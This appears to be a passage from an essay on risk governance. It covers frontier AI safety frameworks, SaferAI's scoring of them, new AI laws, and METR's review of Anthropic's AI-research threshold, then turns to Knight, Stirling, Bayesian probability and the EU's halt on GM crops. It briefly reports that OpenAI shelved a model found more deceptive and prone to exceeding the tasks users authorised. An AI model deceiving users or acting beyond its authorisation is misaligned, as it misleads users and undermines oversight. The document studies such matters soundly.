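Anthropic has attached conditions to its use of the marginal risk argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise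 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed and publicly acknowledged the change. These conditions make a lowered standard visible, but none of them sets a level of absolute risk above which companies may no longer use the argument.

Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their protection or delay until it can. In the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless rival, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

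### What twelve frameworks promise

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published the most detailed comparison of the companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives each framework a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement on every criterion.

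Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
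| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one company had already made each of the promises in the last column, which weakens the excuse that the field is too young to do better. Companies can copy rules about audits and responsible executives from other industries, yet the gap between the median and the best practice is widest there, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The excuse is most plausible for risk analysis, where even the combined best practice reached only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

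Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on a few known categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can only set thresholds for capabilities they have already imagined, so this gap is a fundamental weakness of the approach.

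Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks' wording usually left the company free to decide later. Many frameworks state that a developer "may consider" a pause, or say it will develop safeguards without describing them. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better for the companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

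The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Scoring also took subjective judgement, and the totals depend on the weights. SaferAI took its ideal from Campos and colleagues' framework, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers, so companies lost marks for departing from the scorers' own design. Readers who think that AI should not copy aviation will find the totals less troubling. The findings on risk tolerance and unknown risks depend less on the weights, because nearly every company did badly in these areas. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

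Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026) also notes the lack of quantitative limits. Some critics go further and think that the frameworks imply unearned confidence, because a published threshold suggests that the company knows where danger begins and can tell when a model gets there. Anthropic's own statements partly support these critics. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out its AI-research threshold for new models required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it admits in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Still, even a doubtful threshold requires a company to look for the capability and publish something about what it finds, which it could otherwise avoid doing.

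### From voluntary policy to law

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. The three American laws are compulsory for large developers.

| Measure | When it applies | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
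| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act on these models since August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, with measurable levels of risk based on models' abilities | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework that also covers models used inside the company; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
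| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (developers with annual revenue above $500 million) | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers. The audits could matter more than the fines, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, which SaferAI's researchers could not do.

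None of the four sets a maximum probability of harm. California's law comes closest by defining a catastrophic risk partly by its severity: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it leaves each company to decide how unlikely such an event must be. It also holds each company to its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as breaking a framework is legally unclear. A developer that writes "we may consider a pause" can hardly be in breach, so the law could encourage vague drafting unless regulators or auditors insist on detail.

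### Two tests in the autumn of 2026

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

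The decision shows that a leading developer will give up a planned release for safety reasons, even when this puts it at a disadvantage in a highly competitive market. It is much weaker evidence for the value of capability thresholds. The tests measured what the model tended to do, while the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework covered what a model could help someone do in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research. A model can fall below all of these thresholds and still be unfit for release because it misleads its users. OpenAI also judged the result against its own standards, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

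Anthropic's test concerned the capability threshold for AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had been checking the company's claims all year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was nearly worthless as a guide to the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse.

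In August Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which put it below the threshold. METR's researchers then saw the private version of the report. They agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

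A gap of 0.03 would matter only if someone could measure the pace of progress that finely, and METR's broader study shows that no one is close to doing so. Its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

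Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that doubling the overall pace of progress would take far more than a doubling in researchers' output, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work would have to go four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra's calculation and the staff's reports support each other, although the calculation rests on a very simple model of research and the reports on people's impressions of their own work.

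On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

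Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration in progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will make its safety decisions too late. In an earlier version of the filing, the company conceded that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to declare the threshold met early, provided that the declaration leads to action.

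Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, however. The filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic had also used its right to redact METR's study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other developers. Zinner adds that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress would add to the danger that the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions leave the public to trust METR's summary and the company's word.

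The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the event. Anthropic did narrow its definition in July, but in November it declared the threshold met when it could have kept disputing small numerical differences. That counts against the prediction. The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen safeguards before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. Under the current policy, it must make progress on its own security and monitoring plans and report publicly on that progress.

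It is unclear whether meeting the AI-research threshold triggers either of two further duties. First, an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold, but Anthropic announced that its rate of progress had met the threshold and did not name a model that had. Second, Anthropic promised to delay development, but only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. In the same filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

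## Can incomplete knowledge be turned into probabilities?

A limit such as one death a year among 10,000 people is useful only if somebody can estimate how many will die. For many emerging technologies, nobody has the figures to do this. For example, nobody knows how many groups are trying to build biological weapons with the help of AI. Critics such as Andy Stirling argue that officials who produce a probability anyway mislead themselves and the public. Bayesian statisticians reply that people can put a probability on anything they are unsure of, and that they usually make better decisions when they do.

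### Knight's manufacturer

The critics rely on a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) described three ways of arriving at a probability. People can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the shape of the die. They can find the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires among similar houses. In the third case, they can only estimate, as a manufacturer does when deciding whether to enlarge a factory, because too few other expansions are similar enough to count how often they succeed. Knight used "risk" for only the first two cases and called the third "uncertainty".

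A company that insures 10,000 similar houses, each with one chance in 1,000 of burning down in a year, can expect about ten fires a year and set its premiums accordingly. Grouping the houses turns unpredictable losses into a fairly steady cost, which an insurer cannot do for a single factory unlike any built before.

Knight also made two concessions that weaken the distinction. He accepted that it is one of degree, since no two houses are identical and hardly any decision is entirely unlike all others. He also accepted that people often put probabilities on unique events. The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out and how far to trust that estimate. For someone facing a single decision, Knight wrote, there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty".

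### Stirling's four cells

Stirling derives the four kinds of incertitude from two questions about a decision. The first is whether there is a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the outcomes. The second is whether people know what the outcomes could be and agree on how to describe and value them. In *Keep it complex* (2010), a commentary in *Nature* that drew on academic papers going back to the 1990s, Stirling matched each combination of answers with suitable methods.

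| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | *Risk*: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | *Ambiguity*: multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops and other ways of recording disagreement |
| **No sound basis for probabilities** | *Uncertainty*: scenarios, sensitivity analysis, decision rules that need no probabilities | *Ignorance*: monitoring, reversible steps, flexible commitments, a diversity of options |

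Stirling accepts risk assessment for road and airline safety statistics, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use, but complains that experts treat most other problems as if they also belonged in the first cell. Better forecasts would not remove ambiguity, which can persist even after the event. An ecologist could count exactly how many herons the drones drove away last year, and the council could still argue over whether this was a serious harm. Ignorance differs from a bad estimate because people have not thought of the outcome at all. The people who first approved chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, for example, had not considered the possible loss of ozone.

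The second question combines not knowing the possible outcomes with disagreeing about them, though people can disagree about outcomes they all foresee. Suppose the residents of one town share the same aims for a new chemical but know nothing about its effects, while those of another know equally little and also disagree about their aims. Stirling's grid puts both towns under ignorance, although the second has to negotiate as well as take care. Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, avoid this problem by separating three levels of knowledge from whether the parties share values, which gives six cells. Stirling would probably not object to the change, since *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) calls the grid a heuristic rather than a taxonomy because the four conditions usually occur together.

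### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a city has to choose between a network of drone depots and a fleet of electric vans. The result depends on demand for deliveries over the next ten years. The figures are net benefits in millions of pounds.

| Demand | Drones | Vans |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 |
| Moderate | 40 | 20 |
| Low | −200 | 10 |

The first consultant gives these futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding the products gives the drones 52 (60 + 12 − 20) and the vans 25. The second consultant gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the drones score −38 and the vans 19. Neither has a record of earlier drone cities to support these probabilities. If the council hires only one of them, it will receive a firm recommendation and will not learn that the other would have advised the opposite.

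A sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer depends on the probabilities. The vans are better if the probability of low demand is above 25%, however the rest is divided between the other two futures. The drones are better if it is below about 9%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely high demand is compared with moderate demand. The council may find it easier to decide whether the probability of low demand is above 25% than to agree on an exact figure. In *Illuminating neglected uncertainties*, Stirling wants analysts to make such results one of the main ways they report their findings, instead of leaving them in technical appendices.

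The council could also use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The vans earn at least 10 and the drones could lose 200, so this rule favours the vans. Another is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned in the same future. The greatest regret is 70 for the vans, if demand is high, and 210 for the drones, if demand is low, so this rule also favours the vans.

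But a third rule that Stirling mentions, choosing the option with the best possible outcome, favours the drones. The council therefore has to decide how cautious to be, which is a value judgement that data on deliveries cannot settle.

The regret rule has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option nobody wants can change how it ranks the others. Suppose somebody proposes landing pads on every roof, which would earn 300 if demand is high but lose 500 if it is moderate and 2,000 if it is low. Both consultants would calculate a heavy loss, and nobody on the council wants the scheme. But with it on the list, the greatest regret from buying vans rises to 270 (300 − 30), while the greatest regret from the drone network stays at 210, so the rule now ranks the drones above the vans. Comparing expected values never has this effect, which is one reason many economists prefer to accept doubtful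 probabilities.

### Energy studies and reactors

Stirling's best-known evidence that experts overstate their knowledge comes from energy policy. Economists have long tried to put a monetary value on the damage that different ways of generating electricity do to health and the environment, so that governments can choose the least harmful. Stirling, who considers this one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison, compiled the results of 63 studies. Many of them reported little or no uncertainty, yet the estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that, in Stirling's view, the results could justify almost any ranking.

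When respectable studies give narrow ranges but disagree a thousandfold, that is strong evidence of overconfidence. Either the ranges are too narrow or the analysts measured different things, and a minister who reads only one study will not know which. Some analysts of coal power, for instance, counted the damage from global warming and others left it out.

Overlapping ranges of estimated damage are weak evidence that any ranking of the technologies is defensible. One analyst might put the damage from coal at 1 penny per unit of electricity and the damage from wind at 0.1 pence. Another, who values human life much more highly, might put them at 50 pence and 5 pence. The range for coal (1 to 50) overlaps the range for wind (0.1 to 5), but both analysts think coal does ten times as much damage. The ranking is in doubt only if analysts who make different reasonable assumptions order the technologies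 differently, and overlapping ranges cannot show how often that happens.

Nuclear safety is a clearer example of a probability estimate that proved wrong. Stirling writes in *Politics in the language of uncertainty* that regulators' models suggested an average reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. For the world's roughly 400 reactors, that means less than one such accident every 2,500 years. But Chernobyl had a large release in 1986, and so did three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Stirling puts the observed rate at worse than one in 4,000 years of reactor operation, or about one accident somewhere in the world every ten years.

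This comparison counts Fukushima three times, although a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting the accident once halves the rate, but still leaves it more than a hundred times higher than the models' estimates.

The same case also gives some support to defenders of probability. Stirling could expose the error by comparing two frequencies only because the engineers had committed themselves to a number. If they had merely called a large release "very unlikely", they could still defend that claim today.

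### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which can rest on judgement as well as on counting. Two mathematicians, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, independently worked out this idea around 1930, using bets. Suppose someone will pay up to 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and also up to 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell that person both tickets for £1.20 and will pay out £1 whatever the weather. People can avoid such certain losses only if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The argument does not depend on a record of past cases, so it applies to Knight's factory as well as to a die.

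Stirling's 2016 chapter cites de Finetti's remark that probabilities "do not exist" to support its claim that probabilities break down outside the risk cell. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, explains that de Finetti took probability to be the logic of consistent belief, not a property of the world like mass or temperature. On this view, the crash rate of a familiar drone expresses somebody's belief just as much as a guess about a new model does. De Finetti's view therefore rules out the boundary that Stirling wants to draw.

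In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter similarly argues that every probability people use rests on judgement, apart from a few cases such as dice, shuffled cards and large collections of gas molecules. But these judgements can be tested. Even though nobody can measure the "true" chance of rain tomorrow, people can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. Knight made a related point in 1921 when he observed that people judge someone's reliability by that person's record in all sorts of situations.

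Spiegelhalter also describes what can happen when officials leave out the numbers. In 1961 President Kennedy asked military advisers to assess a CIA-sponsored plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They gave it a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The invasion was a fiasco. British intelligence analysts must now use "likely" to mean a chance of between 55% and 75%. A council that hears only that low demand is "possible" will likewise supply its own figure. If it builds the drone network to get the best average result, it is treating the chance of low demand as less than one in four, even if nobody has mentioned a number.

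A critic could object that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In Knight's example of an urn, suppose one person has counted 50 red and 50 black balls, and another knows only that the urn contains balls of those two colours. Both will give red a probability of one half. They then draw a ball ten times, putting it back each time, and see red eight times. The person who counted stays at one half. The other, who at first thought every mixture equally likely, moves to three quarters (9/12). A Bayesian can therefore describe the weakness of a belief by how far new evidence would shift it, but an official report that prints only "50%" will lose that information.

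The reply has more trouble with disagreement. The rule about bets keeps each person consistent, but the city's two consultants are both consistent and still recommend opposite things. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that rational people with the same information should, at least ideally, give the same probabilities, but in practice specialists often don't. Sue Mayer and Stirling observed in a 2004 article, republished by GMWatch as *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, that molecular biologists tend to be much more confident than ecologists that they can predict the hazards of a modified plant from its parent and the inserted genes. Averaging the two groups' probabilities would produce a figure that neither believes and hide the reason for the disagreement.

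Forecasts of rare events are also harder to check. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but someone who predicts one accident in a million years may not get enough evidence to test that estimate within their career. A good record on short-term questions gives only limited reassurance about such predictions.

The Bayesians have the stronger argument on whether people *can* state a probability, and a rough number is usually more useful than a vague word. Stirling's practical advice still holds, because it is mostly about how many numbers to publish and how to explain them. Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. *Keep it complex* gives the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations on interest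 rates and their reasons. The committee still sets one rate, and for many years the Bank also published its inflation forecasts as charts of probabilities.

### When people disagree about what matters

Under ambiguity, even perfect forecasts may not settle a decision. Advisers on a new technology might ask whether it is safe, which of the alternatives is safest, or whether it is worse than what people use now. The same evidence can support different decisions depending on which question they ask.

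Voting does not always settle such a dispute. Suppose again that patients, coastal residents and manufacturers rank three causes for a research funder, and that majorities prefer dementia care to flood defence, flood defence to batteries, and batteries to dementia care.

Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the result, because the option held back until the last round will win. If the groups first choose between dementia care and batteries, batteries win and then lose to flood defence. If they start with dementia care and flood defence, dementia care wins and then loses to batteries.

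The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem goes beyond simple majority voting. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
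- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Stirling correctly concludes from this work that, under ambiguity, scientific analysis need not produce a single answer. But it does not follow that definitive science-based decisions are a contradiction in terms, as Stirling also claims. Arrow proved that every rule fails for some sets of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble. For example, if the manufacturers ranked dementia care first, it would beat both its rivals.

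Arrow's proof also concerns preferences, so it is irrelevant to whether a solvent causes tumours. And it applies to rankings, which do not show how strongly people feel. HSE avoids this problem by converting deaths and costs into pounds. But somebody has to choose the conversion rate, and Stirling is right that chemists and engineers have no special authority to choose it.

### Mapping the disagreement

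In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) tried to find out what expert advice would look like if it were not forced into a single answer. They used multicriteria mapping to appraise a genetically modified oilseed rape, interviewing twelve specialists from government, universities, industry and campaign groups in 1998 and 1999. The food company Unilever funded the work, and Mayer directed the campaign group GeneWatch UK.

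Each specialist considered six ways of growing the crop: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and genetic modification under three different policies. The specialists added 18 other options and chose their own criteria for judging them all, 117 criteria in total. They then scored each option on each criterion, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones, and gave each criterion a weight. The researchers showed how changes in the weights would affect the results, and the specialists could then revise their figures.

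Suppose one specialist gives organic farming 80 points for wildlife and 40 for farmers' income, and gives a genetically modified crop 50 for wildlife and 90 for income. Organic farming wins by 68 to 62 if wildlife carries 70% of the weight, but the modified crop wins by 70 to 60 if the two criteria count equally. Analysts often combine such scores into one overall ranking. Stirling and Mayer instead kept each specialist's results separate, so readers could see which assumptions produced which ranking.

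The specialists differed mainly over which issues to include and how to judge performance on them. Technical uncertainties and weights mattered less. The official regulatory process left out some of every participant's criteria, including those of participants from government and industry. But the results also had much in common. Specialists with a wide range of views rated organic farming above the genetically modified crops on environmental criteria, and it tended to do best overall, though some disagreed. One participant from industry rated it as highly as any of the modified crops. One opponent of genetic modification conceded that some modified crops, at their best, might do as well as some alternatives at their worst.

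Although the study was designed to bring out disagreement, it produced near agreement on one question, which is further reason to doubt that ambiguity makes definite conclusions impossible. But the answer itself deserves limited weight, because only twelve people took part, one of the two researchers worked for a critic of the technology, and no ordinary members of the public were involved. Anyone who thought it simply wrong to alter a plant's genes also could not express that view as a score to be weighed against farm income.

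Later researchers addressed some of these limits. Deliberative mapping, described in the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, brings citizens' groups into discussion with specialists. Researchers have applied it to radioactive waste and the shortage of donor kidneys in Britain. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, a European project on obesity interviewed more than 180 people in nine countries about 12 policies.

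Officials had told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but he recalls that the cabinet minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. One minister's reaction is slight evidence that governments can use plural advice. Such advice also carries a danger, because a minister with five expert opinions can pick the most convenient. Companies delayed controls on asbestos, tobacco and lead in petrol partly by stressing how much scientists did not know.

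Stirling concedes that plural advice can be manipulated, but thinks the pressure would at least be easier to see. A minister who picks the most optimistic of five published opinions has to defend the choice, whereas one given a single agreed text can blame the experts. This works only if someone asks the minister for reasons and the law allows action before the experts agree.

### Planning for what nobody has thought of

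Ignorance is a problem even for Bayesians. They can set aside some probability for "something else", but nobody can calculate what the drones would earn in an undescribed future. The city can still calculate how bad that future would have to be to change its decision. Suppose the first consultant reserves 5% for futures missing from the list and scales down the other probabilities to make room. The drones remain the better choice unless the missing future would be more than £500 million worse for them than for the vans. Whether a difference that large is possible depends on how much the city has committed and how easily it could withdraw.

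Under ignorance, Stirling advises governments to ask whether a technology's effects are reversible, how firmly industries and institutions will be tied to it, and whether several different approaches could proceed side by side. Governments can ask these questions without identifying the surprise in advance. The questions reflect Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct. Croy's objection that flexibility costs money and that nobody knows how much of it to buy also applies here.

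Regulators can also look for properties that would make an unknown harm hard to undo. Stirling's 2016 chapter lists mobility, persistence in the environment and accumulation in living things. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed safe because they were inert, but being inert also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. A regulator who treated persistence as a warning sign could have limited them without predicting the damage to ozone. But that regulator would also have restricted persistent substances that turned out to be harmless, and would have left more households with refrigerators that could leak poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide.

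Robust decision-making also favours flexibility, and it applies to futures that people can describe. Oehmen and Kwakkel define it as assessing how plans perform across a broad range of possible futures in order to minimise regret. Analysts typically run each plan through a computer model many times, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and redesign it. The city's analysts would notice that the drone network fails only when demand is low, because the money has already been spent on depots. They might propose starting with one trial depot and adding more if customers come. Suppose this plan earns 70 if demand is high, 30 if it is moderate and −20 if it is low.

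| Test | Full drone network | Vans | Trial depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, first consultant | 52 | 25 | 49 |
| Expected value, second consultant | −38 | 19 | 22 |
| Worst case | −200 | 10 | −20 |
| Greatest regret | 210 | 70 | 30 |

The trial comes within 3 points of the best option on the first consultant's figures and is the best option on the second's, so the council no longer has to choose between the two sets of figures. A council that could not afford any loss would still buy the vans. The method works only with futures that somebody has put into the model, so strictly it deals with uncertainty rather than ignorance. The trial still gives some protection against ignorance, because the city could close a single depot fairly cheaply whatever went wrong.

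The city could also protect itself through diversity, using vans in some districts, bicycle couriers in others and drones in one, so that a hidden fault in any of them would not stop all deliveries. It would lose some economies of scale, and the mixture would not help if people went back to the shops. Specialists on all sides in Stirling and Mayer's study valued a mixture of farming methods for this kind of reason.

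Monitoring gives people a chance to notice a surprise early. In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica using measurements they had begun in the 1950s, long before anybody suspected refrigerants of damaging it. But noticing a harm helps only if people can still reverse it. The chlorofluorocarbons used as refrigerants stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the ozone layer is still recovering.

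### Cells and classes

Stirling's cells resemble the four classes of risk in the International Risk Governance Council's framework, but the two schemes only partly match. The council's "simple" class corresponds to Stirling's risk, and both schemes include ambiguity. The council's "uncertain" class is broader than Stirling's uncertainty, and its "complex" class has no cell of its own and could fall under either risk or uncertainty.

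The more important difference is how officials would use them. Renn's screening board assigns a problem to a class, and the class determines who may join the discussion. Stirling expects to find all four conditions in the same problem, so nobody has to decide whether drones are "complex" or "ambiguous" before residents can speak. The company also gains less from having its product labelled a technical matter.

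However, the city loses the main reduction in work that Renn's scheme offered. Stirling's grid helps officials choose methods once they have decided to look closely at a problem, but they still need a way to decide which of several hundred applications deserve more than a routine risk assessment. They can't select applications just by looking for ambiguity and ignorance, because anyone can find some of both even in a licence for a burger van.

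## Did Europeans reject the risks or the purposes of genetically modified crops?

The European Union had stopped approving genetically modified crops when Stirling and Mayer were interviewing specialists about modified oilseed rape. The halt lasted six years, and people still disagree about its cause. Many defenders of risk-based governance think public fear blocked a technology with a good safety record. But many advocates of responsible innovation think officials kept reassuring people about safety when people were also asking what the crops were for.

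### One government in favour

Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, barred anyone from releasing a genetically modified organism in the European Community without official consent. A company applied to one country, whose experts judged whether the organism might harm human health or the environment. If the experts were satisfied, other countries could still object, in which case ministers voted. Ministers could approve the product by a weighted majority, but could change the Commission's proposal only unanimously. If they did neither, the Commission approved the product itself. Every country then had to admit it, although a government with grounds to think it dangerous could ban it temporarily under a "safeguard clause".

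The law was precautionary because it let regulators act before anyone was hurt. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) recall in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that many people in industry and the Commission hoped this would prevent public opposition. But officials could refuse a crop only on the grounds that it might do harm. Some critics wanted a "fourth hurdle", a test of social and economic need in addition to the usual tests of safety, quality and efficacy. The Commission opposed making this a general requirement.

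In April 1996 the Commission authorised imports of a soya bean that Monsanto, an American company, had modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The first cargoes arrived that November. Exporters had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, and nobody had to label the bread, margarine and biscuits that contained them. Greenpeace started a campaign across Europe.

The next product was Bt176, a maize that makes its own insecticide. When ministers discussed it in June 1996, only France was prepared to vote for it. Under the voting rules, the other governments could not stop it unless they united behind an alternative, and the Commission announced its approval in December. Within three months, Austria, Luxembourg and Italy used the safeguard clause to ban the maize, though Italy soon withdrew its ban. France refused to let its own farmers grow the crop it had supported. A new French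 government allowed them to in November 1997, but environmental groups appealed, and the country's highest administrative court suspended the decision the following September.

The EU approved no new genetically modified products after April 1998. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations. The moratorium was never written into law, but it lasted until 2004.

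### What 55 groups wanted to know

Marris and Wynne had begun planning their study, known in the field as PABE, in December 1996, a month after the soya arrived. The Commission paid for it. Ortwin Renn, who later wrote the International Risk Governance Council's framework, took part for Germany.

The researchers recruited 432 people in 55 groups, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The sample was too small to represent the population of Europe, so they aimed for variety, including churchgoers, unemployed people, pensioners, parents of young children, country dwellers and people with a scientific education. They left out farmers and anyone who worked in biotechnology. The discussions took place between September 1998 and the autumn of 1999. Each lasted two hours, and three of the groups in each country met twice.

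For the first half hour, people talked about food and farming in general. Except in Germany, nobody had told them the real subject beforehand, so they could not read up on it. The researcher then introduced genetically modified organisms with a short definition and examples such as herbicide-tolerant soya, fast-growing fish and rice with extra vitamin A. Near the end, the groups discussed typical statements from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation.

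Marris and colleagues found that the groups kept returning to the same twelve questions. People asked why the crops were needed and who would benefit. They asked who had made the decision, why nobody had told them before the food was in the shops, and why they could not choose to avoid it. They also asked whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and whether anybody would follow the rules in practice. They wanted to know who had assessed the risks, whether the assessment covered the long term, and how officials had allowed for what nobody could know. Finally, they asked what plans existed for unexpected harm and who would be responsible for it. A safety assessment of the kind the 1990 law required would address only a few of these questions.

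The questions about need and risk were connected. Participants assumed that a new technology would have unforeseen effects, and they did not blame scientists for this. Because they expected surprises, they wanted a good reason to accept them. One person remarked that if tomatoes were about to die out and only genetic modification could save them, people would agree to try it. But Europe already had more food than it needed. Marris and colleagues conclude that people were weighing uncertainty against need, while officials expected them to weigh risk against benefit.

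Most participants readily admitted that they knew little about genetics, but they reasoned from what they knew of insects, farms and offices. They asked whether maize that killed pests would kill useful insects too, how soon the pests would become resistant, and whether farmers would spray more weedkiller on soya that could survive it. Official assessors had left some of these questions out of their early work and considered them only after the controversy began.

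### Ten beliefs about the public

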